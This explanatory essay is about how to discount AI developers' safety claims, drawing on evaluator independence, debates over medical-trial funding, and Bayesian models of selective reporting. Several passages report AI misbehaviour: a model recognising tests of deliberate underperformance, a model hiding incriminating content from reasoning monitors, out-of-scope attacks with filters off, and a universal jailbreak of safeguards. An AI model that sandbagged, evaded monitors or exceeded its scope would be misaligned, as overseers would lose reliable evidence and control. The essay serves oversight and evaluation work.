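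Developers also hold evidence that outsiders can't produce. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to expect that a high score could block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases Apollo found at least moderate signs in its reasoning that it had recognised a test of its behaviour. This makes the correct answers less reassuring, and Apollo could find it only because the developer cooperated.

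A developer's advice on getting higher scores in tests of dangerous capabilities is fairly easy to trust, because high scores make its product look more dangerous. Its advice on testing how a model tends to behave deserves more suspicion, because it could steer evaluators towards situations in which the model behaves well. OpenAI says its playbook does not settle how outsiders should run tests of behavior.

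The same reasoning applies to tests that use the developer's materials. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious requests supplied by OpenAI and found a single attack that worked across them. OpenAI's choice of requests doesn't weaken that finding. If AISI had found no successful attack, the reason could have been that OpenAI chose requests its safeguards handled well.

Some restrictions on evaluators also have a reasonable purpose. Companies told Reuters they worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, and METR does work with several competing developers. Inviting an evaluator is also quicker than waiting for a government to write rules and hire experts, which matters when a company releases new models every few months. But companies tend to decide for themselves when to invite one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, recommends third-party assessments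 "where appropriate".

### What each remedy would change

Most proposals for making evaluators more independent remove only some of the developer's influence.

| Remedy | What the developer would lose | What it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators refuse cash | The power to reward them with fees | Choice of evaluator, and control over access and publication |
| A pooled fund | Direct payment of its own evaluator | Control over access, and a say in how the fund spends its money |
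| Assignment by a regulator | Choice of evaluator, and the threat of not inviting it back | Control over access, unless the law guarantees it |
| Required levels of access | The power to restrict data, time or staff | Choice and payment of the evaluator |
| Mandatory audits | The option of having no audit | Usually choice and payment of the auditor |
| Compulsory insurance | The benefit of hiring a lenient assessor | Information that the insurer doesn't know to ask for |

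A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, similar to the central pool in Gujarat, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first contributors. This would give evaluators a steadier income than donations do. But if the Forum, a developers' association, also decided who received the money, evaluators would have to please several developers instead of one. The fund would be more convincing if the companies had no say in its grants.

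Requiring a set level of access would address problems that money doesn't solve. One proposed scale has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Under such a scale, a company would have to say whether its "independent assessment" was a six-week visit or permanent access to its records. Auditors could also examine sensitive data in a secure computing environment from which they can't take copies. That would reduce the risk of leaks, though the public still wouldn't see the evidence.

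The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar schemes developers would typically choose and pay their auditors. In Gujarat, that arrangement produced unreliable reports, even though plants had faced mandatory audits by certified auditors for more than a decade before the experiment.

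California's governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to embed evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who worked on both laws, points out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Licensing can set a minimum level of competence, but evaluators would still have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

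AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An auditor that misses a risk may lose some of its reputation, whereas an insurer that underestimates one has to pay for the damage. Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for insurers to cover. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million, so its financial incentive to reduce the risk is one hundredth of what it would be if it had to cover all the damage. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

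Having a regulator assign evaluators would be closest to what worked in Gujarat. This would be harder for AI, because few organisations have the necessary skills and many of their staff have worked for a developer. A lottery among four or five qualified evaluators would still prevent a developer from picking the one it expected to be most lenient. The regulator could pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests with the same prompts, tools and computing limits. The first team wouldn't know in advance which tests would be repeated, so it would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

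## How much to discount a safety claim

Until a regulator assigns evaluators to AI developers, readers have to decide for themselves how much to discount a safety claim when the developer produced or paid for the evidence. People who review medical trials have long disagreed about whether the funder's identity should affect that decision at all.

### Judging the method and not the funder

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman thought it shouldn't. Rothman (1993), in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, likened the growing concern with scientists' financial ties to a campaign that judged people by their associations. The medical journal *JAMA* later required an academic statistician to analyse the data before it would publish an industry-sponsored trial. Rothman and Evans (2006), in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, agreed that companies had often misbehaved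 but called the rule inequitable. They asked in which scandals the company's statistician had been at fault, and which ones an academic's review would have prevented. Academics have biases too, they added, and regulators don't usually scrutinise academic work as intensely. (Rothman disclosed that he worked for a non-profit research organisation with drug companies among its clients.)

*JAMA* dropped the rule in 2013 because it had found no significant changes in study results, according to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*. This only partly supports Rothman and Evans, because a company that expects someone to redo its analysis has a reason to get it right the first time. The check may therefore improve analyses even when it finds nothing to change.

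*Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) gives a more specific reason for leaving the funder out of a trial's rating. Sterne saw little evidence that company trials use worse methods or involve more fraud, and noted that skilled staff usually run them by detailed written procedures. In his view, the main problems are that companies choose convenient comparators and leave some results, or whole trials, unpublished. Averaging the published trials then gives a biased answer, even though each may be accurate, because the unfavourable ones are missing. Sterne thought this had happened with the influenza drug Tamiflu.

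Sterne still proposed that every Cochrane review should display and discuss conflicts of interest, and that reviewers should respond to company funding by searching harder for unpublished evidence and looking closely at the comparator.

### Counting funding as a risk of bias

Lisa Bero, senior author of the Cochrane review on sponsorship, disagreed in 2013. She argued that funding source fits the definition of a bias, that studies had shown its effect, and that the existing checklist didn't capture it. She wrote that her opponents assumed reviewers can identify every way a sponsor influences a result, measure each one perfectly and correct for it. She also warned that funding can bias a field in which companies pay for every study and reviewers have no independent results for comparison.

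Others have since taken up her proposal. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* recommends that regulators rate funding and authors' conflicts of interest as a separate item. It cites 2014 advice from the US National Academies that reviewers of chemicals for the EPA should consider funding when they assess bias. Reviewers can do this without automatically excluding industry studies.

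Sterne and Bero largely agree about what sponsors do, but disagree about where to apply the discount. Sterne's approach works for a reviewer who has all the available trials of a drug and can look for missing ones. Someone reading a single safety claim has no pooled result to correct, so any discount has to apply to the claim itself.

A flat penalty for company money treats a sponsor that registered its plan and released its data the same as one that did neither. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, a Cochrane review, looked instead at what the sponsor controlled. It rated a trial at high risk of bias if the company that paid for it also employed the lead author or the statistician, or helped to analyse the data, write the report or approve the final version. That rule would put nearly every system card at high risk, which is reasonable but doesn't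 help anyone tell a good system card from a bad one.

### Doctors who discounted rigorous trials

Many doctors already discount industry trials. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, and 269 took part. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what its summary disclosed about funding.

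The doctors recognised rigorous trials and trusted them more. They also trusted company-funded trials less than those funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying they marked down industry trials by a similar amount whether the quality was high or low.

This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should be a main factor in its credibility. In a passage quoted by Science-Based Medicine, they suggested that doubts about funding may be less appropriate for a well-controlled, double-blind trial than for a loose one, where conflicts of interest may have more effect on how researchers interpret the data. "Believe the data", an editorial in the same journal, also deplored the doctors' reaction. But NEJM, the journal's publisher, replied in a summary that past events had apparently made doctors sceptical.

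The doctors had a reasonable case for discounting even the rigorous trials, since a short summary may not reveal a poorly chosen comparator or a second trial that the company never published. The experiment can't show whether the discount was the right size. It may also overstate how much doctors discount trials in practice, because the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

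### What a publisher would otherwise have shown

Economists ask what an interested party would have published if the facts had been different. In Milgrom's model in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose products have safety scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally common, and sellers can publish their true score or stay silent. If buyers assumed that silent products averaged 50, every seller above 50 would publish. The remaining silent products would average 25, so sellers above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the sellers with the worst scores stay silent.

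The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a score. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and look like a seller whose test showed nothing. Suppose half of all products are safe, 30% of tests are inconclusive, and sellers publish only good results. Then 15% of all products are safe with inconclusive tests, 15% are unsafe with inconclusive tests, and 35% are unsafe with hidden bad results. A seller's silence therefore lowers the chance that its product is safe from 50% to about 23% (15 out of 65), but doesn't prove that the product is unsafe.

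AI developers can also have good reasons not to publish a result. For example, the details of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker. An omission is more suspicious if the developer used to publish the result. If a score appears in three system cards but not in the fourth, the developer should explain why.

Even a developer that publishes everything can influence readers by how it designs the test. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are safe, and a customer will use any model that has at least a 50% chance of being safe. The developer designs a test that all the safe models pass, along with a quarter of the unsafe ones. Forty models pass, 20 of them safe, so a pass gives exactly the 50% chance the customer requires. The customer therefore uses 20 unsafe models, although nobody has hidden anything and the customer has made no mistake. A stricter test would have served the customer better,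 but the developer would have sold fewer models.

### A pass chosen from several tests

A pass is weaker evidence of safety when the developer chooses which test to report, and we can calculate how much weaker. Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If the developer runs one test and reports the result whatever it is, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in favor of safety.

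Now suppose it runs *k* independent tests and reports a pass if any of them succeeds. A safe system fails all *k* with probability 0.1ᵏ and an unsafe one with probability 0.8ᵏ. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is therefore

LR = (1 − 0.1ᵏ) / (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

To update a belief, we multiply the odds of safety before the evidence by this ratio. Even odds become 4.5 to 1 after an honest pass, or an 82% probability of safety.

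| Tests run | Safe systems with a pass to report | Unsafe systems with a pass to report | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.05 | 67% | 34% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.12 | 53% | 22% |

With ten tests to choose from, a reported pass hardly changes anyone's belief.

The unreported failures can reverse the conclusion. An unsafe system is eight times as likely as a safe one to fail a test (0.8/0.1). If a developer passes one test and fails two, the three results together have a likelihood ratio of 4.5/(8 × 8), or about 0.07. Starting from even odds, a reader who saw all three results would put the probability of safety at about 7%, while a reader who saw only the pass and didn't suspect there were other tests would put it at 82%.

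Readers rarely know how many tests a developer ran. If they think one test and ten tests are equally likely, they should average the chances of a reported pass in the two cases, which gives 95% for safe systems and about 55% for unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.7, which raises belief in safety from 50% to 63%. Averaging the two cases' likelihood ratios instead would give 2.8, which is too high because developers that run ten tests are more likely to have a pass to report.

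The model overstates the discount when the tests overlap. If ten tests always agree, choosing among them doesn't help the developer, and the ratio stays at 4.5. Choosing helps most when the tests differ in format, scoring or elicitation. A developer can avoid the discount by announcing one test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. Honest developers have the most to gain from this, since cautious readers will otherwise discount their results too.

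### Why an admission of failure counts heavily

In the same model, a developer that selects its results reports a failure only if it has no pass to show. A failure report then means that all k tests failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8ᵏ in favour of the system being unsafe. With one test, the ratio is 8 and belief in safety falls from 50% to 11%. With three, the ratio is 512 and belief falls from 50% to 0.2%. With ten, the ratio exceeds a billion, but that figure is unrealistic because no ten real tests are fully independent.

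Reporting a failure also makes a developer's other reports more credible. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to run one test and report it honestly or to run ten and report only the best result. If safe and unsafe systems are equally common, the honest developer reports a failure 45% of the time and the selective one about 5% of the time. After one reported failure, the probability that the developer is honest rises from 50% to 89%. If the same developer later reports a pass for another system, that pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, compared with 1.7 had there been no earlier report of failure.

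This reasoning applies only if the developer could have stayed silent. If a law or an expected leak forced the developer to publish a failure, the failure is still evidence about the system, but its publication is little evidence of the developer's honesty. A developer may also admit a minor fault to make its other claims look credible.

### When selection helps the reader

Selected results are sometimes more informative than random ones. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest results from a large set with the same number drawn at random. They proved that which sample is more informative depends on the shape of the random variation in the data. In their example, the errors follow a bell curve and the selected results are more informative.

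Suppose a test score equals a system's true quality plus a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores will be about 1.54 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reader who knows the developer chose the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than a single random score would give. If extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve, the best score may depend more on luck. A 2017 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues lists such distributions among the cases where selection can harm the reader.

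The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who lets a candidate choose her preferred questions from a larger set. If the candidate does badly even on those, the examiner learns a lot.

A pass–fail test can work the same way if it is hard enough. Suppose 50% of safe systems pass, but only 2% of unsafe ones do. With equal numbers of each, a reader who trusts only the systems that pass classifies 74% of them all correctly. If developers report the best of three attempts, this share rises to 91%, because many more safe systems pass and still few unsafe ones do. With the easier test in the table, allowing three attempts lowers the share classified correctly from 85% to 76%.

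Readers benefit only if they know roughly how many attempts the developer made. They would do at least as well seeing all the results as seeing only the best one, so the finding does not justify hiding the rest.

### Widening an observational result

An observational study needs a discount even if nobody selected the results. One way to set it is to use Stadelmaier and colleagues' prediction interval of 0.64 to 1.56 for 54 pairs of nutrition trials and cohort studies. The natural logs of those limits are about 0.445 either side of zero, and dividing 0.445 by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of about 0.23.

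Suppose an observational study finds a risk ratio of 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.95. Its standard error on the log scale is 0.028. Adding the typical disagreement with trials gives

√(0.028² + 0.227²) ≈ 0.229

The interval widens to about 0.57 to 1.41. The original interval excluded any increase in risk, but the wider one is compatible with an increase of 41%. Without other evidence, there is about a 68% chance that the true ratio in a matching trial would be below 1, whereas the original interval made this look almost certain. The trial and the cohort study pointed in the same direction in 32 of the 54 pairs (59%), though many of the effects were too small for the direction to mean much.

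Collecting more data would hardly narrow the interval, which would run from 0.58 to 1.41 even with no random error. If a study finds no added risk, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05), its widened interval is 0.64 to 1.57, so it can't exclude a 50% increase. Larger effects are easier to distinguish from no effect, even after widening. For a ratio of 0.50 (0.45 to 0.55), the widened interval is 0.32 to 0.79, and for a tenfold risk, like that of lung cancer in smokers, the lower limit would still be more than sixfold.

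The discount may be too large, because part of the spread comes from real differences in the people, doses and length of follow-up. However, the ten pairs that Stadelmaier and colleagues rated "more or less identical" had a prediction interval of 0.57 to 1.96, no narrower than that of the whole set. Ten pairs are too few to show whether closer matching improves agreement. The discount may also be too large for better studies, because more than half of the cohort studies had a high or very high risk of bias, mostly from poor control of confounding.

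Nutrition may also be the wrong comparison. Bröckelmann and colleagues' prediction intervals for other treatments lead to very different results for the same study:

| Comparison used | Prediction interval | A ratio of 0.90 (0.85 to 0.95) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery and other invasive procedures | 0.79 to 1.26 | 0.71 to 1.14 |
| Nutrition | 0.64 to 1.56 | 0.57 to 1.41 |
| Drugs | 0.48 to 2.24 | 0.42 to 1.95 |

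Readers should choose the comparison before they calculate, or they will be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. Any interval taken from medicine is only an educated guess when applied to a study of chatbot users.

The widened interval also treats errors in both directions as equally likely. If we know that healthier people tend to choose a product, we should shift the estimate towards harm as well as widen the interval. The calculation doesn't account for a sponsor's influence, so we should discount for that separately.

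### Studies with the same flaw

Agreement among several studies should add less confidence in a safety claim if the studies could all have gone wrong in the same way than if their likely errors are different.

Suppose ten large studies each have the spread of 0.23 from the nutrition comparison. If their errors are independent, the spread of their average is 0.23/√10, or about 0.07. If they all share one error, the spread stays at 0.23. If half of the variance is shared, averaging ten studies reduces the spread to 0.17, and adding more studies cannot bring it below 0.16. The early studies of hormones and heart disease had a similar problem with shared error.

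Passing several safety tests is weaker evidence of safety when the tests are alike. Three independent passes with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 each have a combined ratio of 91, which raises belief in safety from 50% to 99%. If the three tests always give the same result, the combined ratio is still 4.5 and belief rises only to 82%. Ten tests may all miss the same misbehaviour if they are written in a style that the model recognises as a test.

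Two studies that are likely to err in opposite directions can be stronger evidence than ten that are likely to err in the same direction. If a drug shows no added risk both where doctors give it to their healthiest patients and where they give it to their sickest, confounding is unlikely to explain both results.

### How GRADE and ROBINS-I rate observational evidence

Medical reviewers usually express the discount as a grade rather than a wider interval. Cochrane and many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies traditionally start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, missing studies, or evidence that doesn't closely match the question. They can raise it if the effect is large (usually a risk ratio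 above 2 or below 0.5), if the effect grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding works against the finding.

A claim of no harm can't qualify for the upgrade for a large effect, because its risk ratio is close to 1. It can sometimes qualify for the upgrade for confounding. If doctors gave a drug mainly to frail patients, who would be expected to do badly, and those patients did no worse than others, their frailty can't explain why no harm appeared.

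ROBINS-I is a tool for rating single non-randomised studies of treatments. Reviewers describe a target trial, and then judge how far the study could depart from it because of seven kinds of bias:

- confounding
- how people entered the study
- how the researchers classified who had the treatment
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing data
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- which result they chose to report

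The rating for each can be low, moderate, serious or critical, and the worst one normally sets the rating for the whole study. Under GRADE, an observational study assessed this way can start at high certainty, because reviewers have already considered the lack of randomisation. Confounding usually brings it back down to low.

*The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* criticises the same worst-score rule in a related tool for studies of exposures such as chemicals. Under this rule, a study with one serious flaw gets the same overall rating as a study with serious flaws in almost every area. The article also objects that the tool leaves out funding and the investigators' conflicts of interest, the issue Bero and Sterne disagreed about.

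The direction of a study's bias also matters. A study biased towards finding harm can have the same overall rating as one biased towards finding none. But if neither finds harm, the one biased towards finding it is much more reassuring.

### Questions to ask about a claim

The questions below start with what a safety claim means and end with what to do about it. The example is OpenAI's September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

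1. **What exactly does the evidence cover?** OpenAI's simulation supports only the narrower claim that Astra gets fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on tasks like OpenAI's internal coding.

2. **How likely was the claim beforehand?** Developers try to make each model behave better than the last, but a more capable model can also complete more harmful actions. Even odds are a reasonable starting point.

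3. **Could the result be luck?** Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73, a ratio of 0.47. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.70, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If a few similar tasks produced most of the flags, the interval should be wider.

4. **Could the evidence look like this if the claim were false?** OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in the reasoning that its monitors read. If the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI could test this explanation by planting known violations from each model.

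5. **What would the developer have published otherwise?** OpenAI could choose which comparisons of the two models to emphasise, and outsiders don't know how many it ran. But it also published damaging findings about Astra, which makes heavy selection less likely. It would be reasonable to discount the result as if OpenAI had picked the best of two or three tests, which in the selection model cuts the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to between 2 and 3.

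6. **Did the test include the situations in which the worst harm would happen?** Probably not, because few of OpenAI's coding tasks would give a model a reason to attack somebody else's software.

7. **Has someone with different interests and methods had a fair chance to prove the claim wrong?** In AISI's exercise, with the public product's filters switched off, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that Astra behaves better in general.

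8. **How sure does the reader need to be?** If wrongly trusting a model would cost nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it, the reader should be at least 90% sure that it is safe. Even an honest pass in the selection model reaches only 82% from even odds. A company whose programmers check every change Astra makes has less to lose from a mistake, and could rely on OpenAI's result for ordinary coding. A company that wants Astra to publish software without supervision needs evidence about rare attacks, and AISI's result is a reason not to allow it yet.
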